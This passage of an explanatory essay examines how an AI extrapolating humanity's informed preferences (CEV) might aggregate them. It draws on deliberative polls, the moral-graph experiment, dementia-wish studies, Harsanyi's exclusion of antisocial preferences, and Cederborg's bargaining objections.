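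The voters discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13 and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Each person privately rated every proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), before the event and again at the end. Nobody had to vote in public or reach a consensus. A control group of 844 people rated the proposals over about the same period without the briefings or discussions, and their views hardly changed.

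Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other. The average ratings for five of them were:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
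| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

Some of these changes were very large for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted to admit fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The share of Democrats who supported the savings bond fell from 62% to 21%, although a Democratic presidential candidate had made it central to his campaign.

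Each party moved toward the other on some issues. Republicans moved a long way on immigration, while Democrats moved more on the economy, where they worried about the national debt and about setting one minimum wage for places with very different costs. On refugees and the trade agreement, Democrats also became more confident in their original views.

The parties' average ratings moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 18, the change was unlikely to be due to chance, and on another, the trade agreement, both parties ended up in favour. But the parties remained far apart. If we average the published ratings across all 26 proposals, the gap between the parties fell by roughly a quarter, from about 3.9 points to about 3.0. The parties' average ratings started on opposite sides of the midpoint on every proposal, one in favour and one against, and were still on opposite sides on 17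 of the 26 at the end.

People who started at 0 or 10 also became more moderate on all 26 proposals. Someone at 10 can only stay there or move down, so a few careless answers in the first survey would produce some apparent moderation without any change of mind. The control group would show the same effect, but people who attended moved significantly more than the controls on every proposal.

If extrapolated people behaved like these voters, an AI would find more agreement than there is today, but not near unanimity. The comparison is loose, since extrapolation would give people far more than a weekend's learning. It could bring them much closer together or, as Armstrong feared, draw them towards ideals they disagree about even more.

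### Was it the information?

Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier deliberative polls separated the parts of the process, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. They think people also need to weigh the arguments with others who disagree, so the voters may not have changed their minds just because they learned new facts.

Few political questions depend on a single fact the way the choice between the wells does. In Dallas, many of the voters talked in the discussions about relatives or acquaintances who were living in the country illegally. A Republican who changed his mind after hearing such a story might have learned a fact about how immigration law works in practice, or he might have started to care more about the people it affects.

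The voters' feelings about each other also changed. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' warmth towards Democrats by 14, with almost no change in the control group. Among Republicans who had given extreme answers most often, warmth towards Democrats rose from 5 to 29. This may be good in itself, but it makes the changes in policy views harder to interpret, because it's easier to accept an argument from someone you have come to like, whether or not the argument is good.

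The poll is therefore closer to CEV's clause about having "grown up farther together" than to the one about people who "knew more". It gives some support to Yudkowsky's decision to include both, because an AI that predicted only what people would do with more facts would probably have failed to predict most of what happened in Dallas.

The experiment can't show how much information and discussion each contributed, because the control group got neither. The results also depended on who attended. Since the organisers invited only registered voters, nobody living in the country illegally took part, though five of the 26 proposals were about immigration.

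### Which opinion is the informed one?

Some of the changes faded. Fishkin and colleagues note this briefly in their 2021 paper. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, calls the moderation of people's attitudes a short-run effect and includes a question for students about why participants went back to their old views.

Other effects lasted longer. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found that attendees voted differently from the control group about a year later. According to Persuasion's *Deliberation can save democracy*, the attendees voted overwhelmingly in line with the policy views they held after deliberating, and the organisers saw the same pattern after a second national poll, on climate and energy, in 2021.

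If someone supports the savings bond on Thursday, opposes it on Sunday and supports it again a year later, it isn't obvious which view is their informed preference. Sunday's view is the better guide if they changed back because they forgot the arguments, but the later view may be more their own if they changed back because they were no longer surrounded by friendly people who disagreed with them. Or they may have learned something else during the year. Their ratings would be the same in all three cases, so anyone using deliberation to find people's informed preferences would have to ask them why they changed back.

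### The moral graph

The studies so far measure opinions about policies and candidates. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried something closer to CEV. In an early trial, they asked roughly 500 Americans which of two values is wiser, and used the answers to decide which values a language model should follow. The participants were chosen to match the population by age, sex and political affiliation.

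Each participant picked one of three difficult messages that someone might send to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. In the third, someone asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.

A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed the participants about what a good answer should take into account. If they gave a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to. It summarised each person's answers as a "values card" with a title and a short list of things to attend to. For example, the card "Igniting Curiosity" includes looking for signs of genuine curiosity and for chances to guide someone towards their passions. After merging cards that meant the same thing, the researchers had 85 values.

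GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another. In one, a person who wants to instil discipline realises that they really care about achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be a stronger source of both. Participants read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser. The researchers used "wiser" to mean that the person no longer needs the old value once they learn to choose by the new one, because the new value captures what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns.

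The researchers drew an arrow from an old value to a new one when most participants who judged the change thought it made the person wiser. Each arrow applies to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. They call the resulting network of 100 arrows a moral graph.

### How the graph ranks values

To find the best value for a context, the researchers used PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders developed to rank web pages by the links between them. Each value passes most of its score along its arrows to the values that people judged wiser. In a common version of the algorithm, the score of a value v is

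score(v) = 0.15 + 0.85 × (the total it receives from other values)

where a value with several outgoing arrows divides its score equally among them. Suppose the graph has arrows from obedience to curiosity, from discipline to curiosity, and from curiosity to a sense of purpose:

| Value | Arrows pointing to it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience | 0 | 0.15 |
| Discipline | 0 | 0.15 |
| Curiosity | 2 | 0.15 + 0.85 × (0.15 + 0.15) ≈ 0.41 |
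| Purpose | 1 | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.41 ≈ 0.49 |

More arrows point to curiosity than to purpose, but purpose ranks first because it inherits curiosity's score. Someone who judged curiosity wiser than discipline therefore helped put purpose first, even if she never compared purpose with anything. This is reasonable if wisdom works like height, where anyone taller than Ana is also taller than everyone shorter than Ana. It would be a mistake if people's judgements formed a circle, as with the three flats. Klingefjord and colleagues found only one small circle in their graph and ignored its arrows, though they say the assumption needs more testing.

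The graph avoids one of the main objections to Mill's plural votes by giving extra weight to values that people judge wiser, without giving any to the people who hold them. A participant whose value ranked highest had no more say than anyone else when judging the next story.

Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped the graph would reflect relevant experience without anyone having to choose the experts. They found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value in these conversations was "Informed Autonomy", which came up in 22% of them. As the researchers added more participants' judgements, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it's only one value on one question, and it came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations.

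### Did the participants agree with the result?

Afterwards, the researchers showed each participant their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and asked whether their value's position was fair. Of the participants, 89% said that the graph was fair to their value. An appendix instead describes this figure as the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. These are different claims, because someone can accept that their value was placed fairly and still think it is better than the winning one.

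About 89% of participants also felt that the process represented them well, 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% had gained respect for the other participants. Two comparison groups used Pol.is, a website where people vote on one another's statements, and gave lower ratings on every relevant question. But people may have given high ratings because they enjoy being listened to, even by a chatbot, and the ratings don't show whether the winning values are the ones they would hold if they knew more.

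Some of the agreement also came from how the researchers defined a value. One participant first wrote that abortion is murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. After several questions, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT would help users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted this for Christians but said that she couldn't encourage people to follow a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card would apply only to her own conversations. She repeated that it should apply only to fellow Christians, and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

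The card left out her belief that other religions are false, which was the part of her view most likely to conflict with other people's. The researchers would say that this belief is ideology and that the card captures what she cares about underneath. That may be right for someone repeating a slogan, but this participant had thought about the question and explained her answer twice, so it seems more likely that the method failed to record a real disagreement.

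GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. A good test would be to show a different group a story in which the person moves the other way, from curiosity to discipline. If both groups approved of the change they read about, the arrows would reflect GPT-4's writing more than wisdom. The graph has few circles, which is some evidence against this effect, but weaker evidence than a direct test would provide.

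The graph also differs from CEV in what people have to do. Participants in the trial judged from a few paragraphs whether someone else's change was an improvement. They didn't have to learn much or change their own minds, and the median participant finished everything in 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues see an advantage in this, because anyone can inspect the graph and trace a value back to the people who proposed it, whereas CEV would rely on an AI's hidden predictions. But the graph can only contain values that participants already hold, so if present-day morality contains an error that nobody has noticed, as Yudkowsky feared, interviews won't reveal it. The researchers suggest that a superintelligent AI could propose new values for people to check, but this would depend even more on people not being swayed by a good story.

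The trial stopped before the stage that matters most for AI, which is training a model on the graph and testing whether people prefer talking to it. When Klingefjord and colleagues published the paper, they were still training a model on a new, larger graph and didn't have that result. They also accept that some conflicts are simply about who gets their way, and that the graph can't resolve these.

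### Choosing between an earlier and a later wish

In *Advance Medical Decision-Making Differs Across First- and Third-Person Perspectives*, Toomey, Lewis and colleagues asked 1,445 Americans about patients with dementia. The study bears on whether people want others to follow their better-considered wishes, because the patient has two conflicting wishes and formed one of them under better conditions. Here, better conditions means greater mental capacity, the ability to understand and weigh up a decision, rather than more information.

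Participants first read about someone of sound mind who says whether they would want treatment if they lost much of their mental ability and then developed a fatal but treatable illness. Some participants imagined themselves in this position, some a close friend and some a stranger. All of them then watched a 30-second nature video meant to suggest the passing of time. Next, they read that the person, now in their seventies with Alzheimer's disease, has the illness and says the opposite about treatment.

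The table gives the share of participants who would follow the later wish:

| Patient | Later wish is for treatment | Later wish is against treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 78% | 64% |
| Close friend | 77% | 63% |
| Participant | 59% | 54% |

The traditional view in medical ethics and law is that the earlier wish should be followed, because the patient was able to think it through. Most participants disagreed, even about their own case. But they were more willing to overrule their own later wish than anyone else's, and the gap was 10 to 19 percentage points when the other person was a stranger. They were also more likely to think that a stranger with dementia was still the same "true self" deep down than to think this of themselves. In most of the cases, participants who thought this were also more likely to favor following the later wish.

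Doctors often ask relatives to choose what the patient would have chosen with full capacity. Toomey and colleagues point out that relatives may underestimate how often the patient would have wanted them to follow the earlier wish. These participants leaned towards doing what a friend now says, whereas Yudkowsky worried that people are too fond of meddling in their friends' lives. This gives an extrapolator some reason to ask people how they want others to treat their own future wishes, which CEV's clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" was meant to allow.

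The participants, whose median age was 34, were imagining these situations, and their answers may not match what they would do at a real bedside. Also, the patients described as now wanting treatment were generally happy and those described as now refusing it were generally depressed, so participants may have been responding partly to the patient's mood.

Even if everyone had preferred the earlier wish, they wouldn't necessarily have preferred the better-informed one. The patient could reason more clearly when making that wish but had never had dementia, and now knows what living with dementia is like but can't follow the news or recognise most of the family. Someone who wanted to act on the patient's informed preference would first have to decide whether clear reasoning or experience of dementia matters more.

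## What if a fully informed person still wants to harm others?

A patient's wish about treatment mostly affects the patient, but people also have wishes about what happens to others, and some of those are cruel. More information helps people get what they want, but it may not make them kinder.

Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, a reply to Harsanyi, gives the example of Jones, who wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown and doesn't know that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. If Jones learned this, he would want to go to Los Angeles instead. Now suppose that Jones wants to find Brown in order to hurt him. Learning about the move would still correct his plan, but it would put Brown in more danger.

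In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi held that once the facts are given, psychological drives and not reason determine the direction of our preferences. He thought people's innate drives probably differ little, but their experiences and social influences may differ a lot. So two people with the same information can still want opposite things, and one of them may want something horrible.

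Giving informed preferences extra weight can then make matters worse. Suppose well A is contaminated, and the four residents who have read the report have a private spring and a grudge against everyone else. They want the village to use A. The other six haven't heard about the contamination but want B because it is nearer. With equal weights, B wins 6 to 4. If informed votes count double, A wins 8 to 6. The four would vote the same way without a grudge if A were cheaper to run and they didn't care who got ill.

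### Are cruel preferences mistakes?

In an online discussion of CEV, one critic claimed that most people today think women shouldn't have full rights and that gay people should be killed or severely persecuted. He argued that these are values that more information wouldn't change. In his view, people oppose gay marriage because they simply don't want gay people to marry, not because they've calculated that it does harm in the long run. He offered no evidence that a majority hold the harshest of these views, but his argument is still troubling if a large minority do.

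Another participant replied that many opponents of gay marriage object partly because they believe a god forbids it. If no such god exists, extrapolation would correct the belief, and the objection might disappear with it. Harsanyi describes a kind of hostility that seems even easier to correct. Someone who had a bad teacher may resent a stranger years later because the stranger has a similar accent, without realising why. Most people would probably drop the resentment if they noticed where it came from.

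These replies work when a mistake produced the hostility, but less well when the person was already hostile and found a belief to justify it, as Fred did when he claimed to be killing Steve because Steve hurts people. The AI could at least act on Fred's hope to stop hating, but someone who is proud of his hatred has no such hope.

There is also some experimental evidence of plain spite. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes games designed to reveal a willingness to make others worse off even at a cost to oneself, such as games in which players burn money. This is different from paying to punish someone who has broken a social norm. The players presumably understand that they are destroying another person's money, so ignorance of the consequences is a poor explanation. But a short game doesn't show what players would want after years of reflection, and wanting to persecute a stranger is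 far more extreme than destroying his winnings.

Long reflection might remove a cruel wish, but Regan, like Enoch, asks why the wish a person would have after reflection should count for more than the one they actually have. For cruel wishes, the natural answer is that ignoring them is good for the victims, which is just as much a reason to ignore a cruel wish that would survive reflection.

### Leaving antisocial preferences out

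Harsanyi accepted that a fully informed person might still want to harm others. When he added up people's true preferences, he left out those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however well informed. He argued that our duty to help other people comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another. He still counted the sadist's other preferences in full.

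Excluding antisocial preferences, however, gives up neutrality between preferences. Harsanyi thought we had no rational grounds for defining another person's interests by our own value judgements instead of theirs, and a sadist could accuse him of doing that. Harsanyi can reasonably answer that he also judges preferences by a second standard, the morally protected interests of other people. He can admit that hurting someone would satisfy the sadist and still refuse to count that satisfaction. But someone then has to decide which preferences are antisocial. For example, a resident who wants the man who polluted well A to suffer might be malicious or might just want justice.

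A more even-handed rule would exclude kind wishes about other people as well as cruel ones. In the later paper, Harsanyi excludes all "external preferences", meaning preferences about what other people get, from the social total. Ng likewise argues that society should ignore people's concern for others' welfare, whether altruistic or malicious, when it evaluates outcomes.

This rule is unfair to some preferences but can be fairer to people. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the village's only place at a school in the city, and each values it at 10. Four neighbours are fond of Ana, and each values her getting it at 3. If we count everything, Ana wins by 22 to 10 because she has more friends. If we leave out the neighbours' wishes, Ana and Ben tie at 10.

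If the rule excludes preferences about others, nobody can speak for those who have no vote. In Arbital's account, a small group with strong feelings would stop the AI from letting people hurt animals, but the rule would exclude that group's wish because it is about animals and not themselves. Harsanyi would also leave out preferences about the distant future, and the distant future is much of what CEV is supposed to decide.

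### The "selfish bastards" problem

Arbital describes a case in which this downside would be enormous. Suppose 90% of people, correctly extrapolated, would endorse a world where they have rights but may create and hurt artificial people. They would enjoy this so much that even a strongly opposed minority, including the people who fund and build the AI, couldn't outbargain them.

The builders' usual reasons for giving everyone an equal say are weak here. They can't be fair to the 90% without being unfair to the artificial people. Denying the 90% an equal say wouldn't betray the builders' supporters, since the 90% never supported the project. They also can't defer to humanity's combined wishes as wiser than their own, because those wishes are worse by the builders' own informed standards.

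Arbital suggests a procedure with three stages:

1. The AI extrapolates everyone with equal weight and works out the combined result.
2. It extrapolates the project's contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and they approve or reject the result. If they approve, the AI acts on it.
3. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again, but removes the parts of the extrapolation that would act without concern for others if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on the new result, and if they reject that too, the AI shuts down safely.

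The contributors can't amend anything. They have to judge only whether a result is too horrible to allow, so the AI removes from their extrapolated reasoning any strategy of rejecting a result because they would prefer the next one. It also removes everyone else's worries about the contributors' vote, so the threat of rejection can't influence the first result.

### Is each stage impartial?

The first stage satisfies anonymity and gives everyone in the extrapolation base equal weight. But the artificial people aren't in the base, because nobody has created them yet. Giving existing people equal weight therefore doesn't ensure equal consideration for the artificial people, who have the most to lose.

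The second stage violates equal weight. A farmer who has never heard of the project has no vote, while someone who did half the work might have half the votes. The stage satisfies anonymity only in the weak sense that weighting people by wealth does. Arbital suggests measuring contribution by a mix of what people did, what they could reasonably expect to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. The last criterion would help a poor person who gave everything they had. But none of these criteria measures kindness, and if the contributors were as selfish as the 90%, they would approve the first result.

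In the contributors' defence, they can only say yes or no. Arbital argues that fairness doesn't oblige them to run an AI they would regret having built. This is a convincing reason to shut the AI down, since they could have chosen not to build it at all. It is a less convincing reason to run a different version that gives other people less say, which is what happens if they reject the first result and approve the second.

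A reader gave a more practical reason for favouring contributors. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator. If the aim is to avoid conflict, the obvious approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to fight the project. This may work well, but it gives people more influence if they could cause more trouble.

The filter in the third stage applies the same test to everyone, including the contributors, so it satisfies anonymity. It may or may not satisfy equal weight, because Arbital doesn't specify how to count a person's vote after the AI removes some of their possible selves. Suppose a third of one resident's possible selves would ignore other people if they had unchecked power. Removing those selves leaves her with two thirds of a vote, unless the AI scales the remaining selves up to a full vote. A resident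 with no selves left has no vote.

This filter is also much broader than Harsanyi's exclusion. Harsanyi would ignore a selfish man's wish to hurt people but count the man's wish for clean water, whereas the filter can remove both. The man isn't necessarily worse off, because the remaining selves care about others, including him. So the third stage may come closer to equal consideration than the first, even if it gives people unequal weights.

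Arbital defends the filter as poetic justice, because anyone who thinks it is fine to act unilaterally can't consistently complain when others unilaterally remove them. This doesn't show that the filter is fair. A thief may have no right to complain when someone steals from him, but it can still be wrong to steal from him. The filter also depends on what people would do with unchecked power, which most of them will never have, and it might exclude many who treat their neighbours well.

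### How equal votes can give fanatics control

People can end up with very unequal power even when everyone has one vote. Muehlhauser and Williamson proposed a parliament of one person's possible selves, which can be enlarged to cover humanity by giving each person a delegate. In Arbital's version, taken from Bostrom, delegates bargain as though a lottery would settle the vote, so an option with 1% of the votes seems to have a 1% chance of winning, although the option with the most votes actually wins. If they can't agree, each delegate expects the same small chance of becoming dictator.

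This random-dictator baseline is meant to protect minorities. A majority that ignores them seems to risk losing everything, so it has a reason to compromise. But in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg shows that the baseline also gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others.

Suppose 99% of people want a heaven worth 1 to each of them, and the other 1% want to put everyone else in a hell worth −100. If the future were empty, it would be worth 0. Without a deal, each member of the majority expects

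0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so the majority would gain by giving up the entire future in return for a promise not to create hell. How much they concede depends on how the two sides bargain, but they could rationally accept a deal that gives them almost nothing.

More generally, if a fraction f of people want a hell H times as bad as heaven is good, everyone else starts with (1 − f) − fH. This is negative whenever H is greater than (1 − f)/f, which is 99 for a group of 1% and about a million for one person in a million. The smaller the group, the worse the hell must be to make the total negative, but a superintelligent AI might be able to design one that bad.

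The fanatics may not settle for the majority's resources. In Cederborg's main example, they believe that heretics deserve to suffer and will accept a lesser punishment if it is certain. Some invented values show how this could work:

| Outcome | Value to each fanatic | Value to each other person |
|---|---|---|
| Heaven for all | 0 | 1 |
| Lesser punishment | 10 | −50 |
| Maximum punishment | 100 | −10,000 |
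| No deal (99% heaven, 1% maximum punishment) | 1 | −99.01 |

Both groups prefer the lesser punishment to no deal, so the 99% may vote for their own suffering. The 99% would try to bargain for something milder, but the worse the maximum punishment is, the less the difference between heaven and the lesser punishment matters by comparison. Kind people have no similar advantage, because they don't want anything that the fanatics would give up so much to avoid.

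More information doesn't help here, since Cederborg assumes that every delegate represents a person's wishes perfectly. One reader of his later work doubted that anyone would still want such punishments after extrapolation. That may be true of most fanatics, but the reply works only if it is true of nearly all of them, and nobody has evidence for that. A final human check, sometimes called the Last Judge, might stop a terrible result, but it wouldn't make the bargaining fairer.

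In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that the objection was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't smart enough to implement CEV. The note doesn't propose another starting point.

### Why simple repairs fail

Cederborg considers several replacements in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). If delegates stop bargaining as though a lottery will decide, the fanatics lose their threat, but a united 51% can then do whatever it likes to the other 49%, even if it doesn't care very much. Fear of civil war might restrain such a majority in ordinary politics, but a sufficiently powerful AI could remove that fear.

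Another fix would be to allow only changes that make nobody worse off by their own standards. This rules out the punishments, but in a population of billions it probably rules out everything else too. Some people think it would be terrible for heretics to go unpunished, and the heretics disagree, so any action, including doing nothing, leaves somebody worse off.

The AI could instead try to give everyone equal weight by rescaling their utilities to have the same variance, which measures how widely a person's numbers are spread, and then adding them up. But this can give one person far more influence than others. Suppose there are a million options, and Bob gives 1 to one option and 0 to the rest. His variance is about one in a million, so the AI multiplies his numbers by 1,000 to raise it to 1. Someone who gives 1 to half the options and 0 to the rest has a variance of 0.25, so the AI only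 doubles their numbers. Bob can therefore outvote almost 500 such people. With 10²² options, he could outvote about 50 billion, even if his favourite option is the one they all hate most.

### A say over wishes about yourself

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg proposes limiting which preferences the AI counts. For example, it would count a preference about Steve only if the preference reflects concern for his well-being or he would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else in the extrapolation base. The AI would then not count the fanatics' wish to torture Steve, and they could no longer use it as a threat.

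Like Harsanyi's exclusion, this rule isn't neutral between preferences, but it treats people alike and keeps kind wishes about others. It also leaves more of the judgement to the person the wish is about. Cederborg argues that an AI with this rule would no longer simply do what a group wants, and so would not be a version of CEV. He accepts that someone who wants to hurt everybody would have no reason to support it, but says almost everyone else would have one.

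Applying the rule could still be difficult. An inquisitor may believe that torture will save Steve's soul, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as concern for his well-being. If Steve wants to hurt Ana, her wish for someone to restrain him is partly about Steve, and he presumably wouldn't approve of counting it. A wish to turn the valley into a nature reserve isn't about Steve, but it could force him out of his home.

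The rule also protects only people in the extrapolation base, so it wouldn't stop the 90% from creating artificial people and hurting them. Extending the rule to anyone the AI might create would protect these people, but the AI would then have to work out whether people who don't exist yet would approve of others' wishes about them.

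## Do the values of whoever does the extrapolating enter?

Any rule that excludes cruel wishes depends on someone's view of which wishes are cruel. A designer who excludes nothing has also made a choice. Yudkowsky admitted this about his own proposal, writing that the decision "to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", but he hoped programmers could make that decision without imposing their values on everyone else.

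The programmers' values could enter through five decisions they have to make: whose wishes to extrapolate, what counts as informing people rather than just persuading them, how far to extrapolate, how to combine the results, and whether anyone may inspect the outcome and reject it.

### Five choices about one field

Suppose an AI has to decide what to do with the field by the river. It works out what the ten adult residents would want after a year of reflection and counts their first choices. Six would want a temple and four would want a nature reserve, so the temple wins. The table shows what could have happened if the designer had made one choice differently.

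| What the designer decides | A different choice | What happens to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Whose wishes to extrapolate | Include five children, four of whom would want the reserve | Reserve, 8 to 7 |
| What counts as information | Include a month living beside another valley's reserve, which would win over two temple supporters | Reserve, 6 to 4 |
| How far to extrapolate | Fifty years of reflection, after which three temple supporters would prefer the reserve | Reserve, 7 to 3 |
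| How to combine the results | Add up how strongly people feel | It stays open to all |
| Whether to inspect the outcome | Let a judge who dislikes temples stop the plan | Nobody builds anything |

In the fourth row, each resident gives 10 to their favourite, 9 to the open field and 0 to the remaining option. The open field gets 90, the temple 60 and the reserve 40.

There is a reasonable argument for each of these choices. Children will live with the result the longest, for example, and a month beside a reserve is a good way to learn what one is like. But a designer who knew the residents' views well could use these choices to get the reserve in three different ways without mentioning it in the instructions, which a designer who knew nothing about those views couldn't do.

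### Whose wishes to extrapolate

Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), argues that nobody can design such an AI without making ethical choices of this kind. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he divides them into standing (whose values count), measurement (how to identify those values) and aggregation (how to combine them).

The choice of who has standing, meaning whose preferences count, can greatly affect the result. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the Twitter users who talked to it. This in effect gave those users standing, and they soon taught it to be obscene.

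Designers can't avoid deciding who should count by leaving the question to the AI, because the AI has to ask somebody. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in the United States, where women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Under Yudkowsky's plan, a majority of extrapolated humans would likewise decide whether to include chimpanzees, who would have no say.

Arbital defends leaving animals out at the start partly because we might be wrong to count their wishes, and partly because extrapolated animals might want something horrible, such as to rule over other suffering animals. It concedes that both arguments apply equally well to everybody except the people who build the AI. Its remaining argument, that living people could object, seems to be more about power than fairness. But Arbital also includes small children and tribes who have never heard of AI, on the grounds that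 ignoring powerless living people would be a rotten thing to do. So who gets included depends on the designers' sense of decency as well as on who could cause trouble.

The reader who listed rival starting points in a comment on that page also gives an example. Suppose you became dictator of the world and wanted to be fair. You could divide all resources equally among living people or leave everyone with what they have, and people would have good reason to object to either. Giving each living person equal weight is therefore one of several starting points, and its supporters have to argue for it, just as supporters of the others do.

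### Why not extrapolate only people you trust?

Some participants in online discussions of CEV thought the builders should openly use their own values. One of them argued that leaving out people whose values differ from yours loses you nothing if the result hardly depends on whom you include, and benefits you if it does. He compared including everyone to washing a dirty nappy with a clean shirt and hoping for a good detergent.

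This argument is valid if you care only about the result as you judge it now. But anyone can use it, including people you would hate to see in charge. It also depends on your present judgement being good enough to decide whose values are bad, and doubt about that judgement was the reason for extrapolating.

Another supporter of a small group expected it to respect everyone's wishes anyway. A critic replied that if the supporter really expected the same result, he would have no reason to think the small group was safer. The critic agreed that it was safer, but thought this showed the group would give outsiders less than equal rights.

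*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* concedes that including everybody has one advantage, which is that people who couldn't talk to each other would probably all settle on "all of humanity". It is hard to think of any smaller group that they would all name. In a more recent discussion, a supporter of equal votes gave this as the main reason to keep the rule simple. He argued that the more complicated the details get, the more likely people are to fight over them by racing to build the AI first.

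### Advice for hostile programmers

Yudkowsky's main defence against the charge of imposing his values is a thought experiment about al-Qaeda. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who can build a powerful AI that does what they intend, and who are humble enough to worry that they might ruin the future of Islam by getting something wrong. To find their mistakes, they ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew building the same AI.

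One of them suggests telling Yudkowsky to study the Qur'an and follow it, but another points out that he would never take that advice. They need advice he could accept, and the best argument for it would be that he would want them to follow it too. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to extrapolate rather than trust his present self, and to include the whole world, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims. He then follows this advice.

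Yudkowsky deals with simple selfishness in a similar way. A man called Dennis thinks he should own the world. Anyone may advise Yudkowsky on whether to listen to Dennis, but Yudkowsky deletes the adviser's name from the advice before reading it. Hardly anyone would then recommend giving the world to one person.

Deleting names from a rule isn't enough to make it impartial, because the rule can still favor particular people by description. A mayor could give two votes to anyone with a scar like his nephew's. The conversation with an opponent is a better test, because an opponent would notice the favoritism. But Yudkowsky writes both sides of the conversation. His terrorists have studied Bayesian decision theory and evolutionary psychology, and they fear their own mistakes much as he does. Less philosophical terrorists might advise him to stop building the AI.

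The two sides also expect different results. The terrorists want Yudkowsky to extrapolate to medium distance, even against muddled opposition at short distance, because they think people who reflect for long enough will convert to Islam. Yudkowsky seems to expect otherwise, since he worries about what the terrorists would do if they discovered everybody ends up an atheist. This resembles Mongin's spurious unanimity, where people agree on a plan only because each side expects to win.

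They do share one better reason, though, which is that each side knows it might be wrong and would like to find out before it is too late. That reason would still hold even if both knew they couldn't predict the result. The argument therefore gives good support to extrapolating and to including everybody. It gives much less support to extrapolating any particular distance, because the terrorists chose their distance with a result in mind.

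### Who decides what counts as wiser?

When Atkins suggested that a rare person might have a better goal than the collective, Yudkowsky asked how the AI was supposed to recognise a better goal, since it has to get its idea of "better" or "wiser" from somebody. He illustrated this with an invented word, "flongy". You can't find out what flongy means by asking what you would mean by it if you were flongier, because you would need the definition first.

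The AI can instead start by asking what you would mean by "wise" if you knew more and thought faster. It can then work out what you would be like if you were wiser in that sense, ask this version of you for a better definition, and repeat. The answers may eventually stop changing. But the process starts from your present judgement, and each step takes the result further from what you would recognise.

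Yudkowsky gives a similar answer to people who want the AI to extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred. Someone has to decide that compassion is better. If you can make that judgement, it is already part of you, and the AI can extrapolate it along with your wish to be a better person. He thought that programmers who wrote their own test of wisdom into the AI and used it to pick leaders would be taking over the world by proxy.

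This is a good way to keep the programmers' idea of wisdom out of the result, but it can't keep out their idea of what should come before wisdom. "Knew more" and "thought faster" come first because Yudkowsky put them first. Someone who believes that people need faith before they can reason well about God would put faith first. This choice matters if the starting point affects where people end up, and Carlsmith's examples suggest that it often does.

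### Flint's robot vacuum

In 2022 Alex Flint argued that CEV lacks a theory of what makes an extrapolation wise. His first example is a robot vacuum cleaner, which should be very easy to extrapolate because it has a map of the house, a method of planning and one clear goal. If we let it know more by giving it a floor plan of the whole Earth, and think faster by giving it a better planner, it might vacuum the surface of the Earth.

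Flint contrasts the vacuum, which can't question whether clean floors matter, with a person who has spent a lifetime following the conventions of their home town. We would hope that such a person could become wiser by seeing those conventions as useful but not all-important, and not just get better at following them. He thinks people can change their goals in this way, but that nobody has explained what in people makes this possible. Without such an explanation, designers can't tell whether their model of a person includes that ability. A table of which word tends to follow which in someone's tweets would surely leave it out, but a language model trained on everything they ever wrote might include it.

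One possible answer is that people have wishes about their own wishes, as Fred does when he hopes to stop hating, while the vacuum has none. CEV already includes such wishes under "more the people we wished we were". They explain some growth in wisdom, but not all of it. The person from the conventional town may have no wish to become less conventional until they have an experience that they don't currently wish for.

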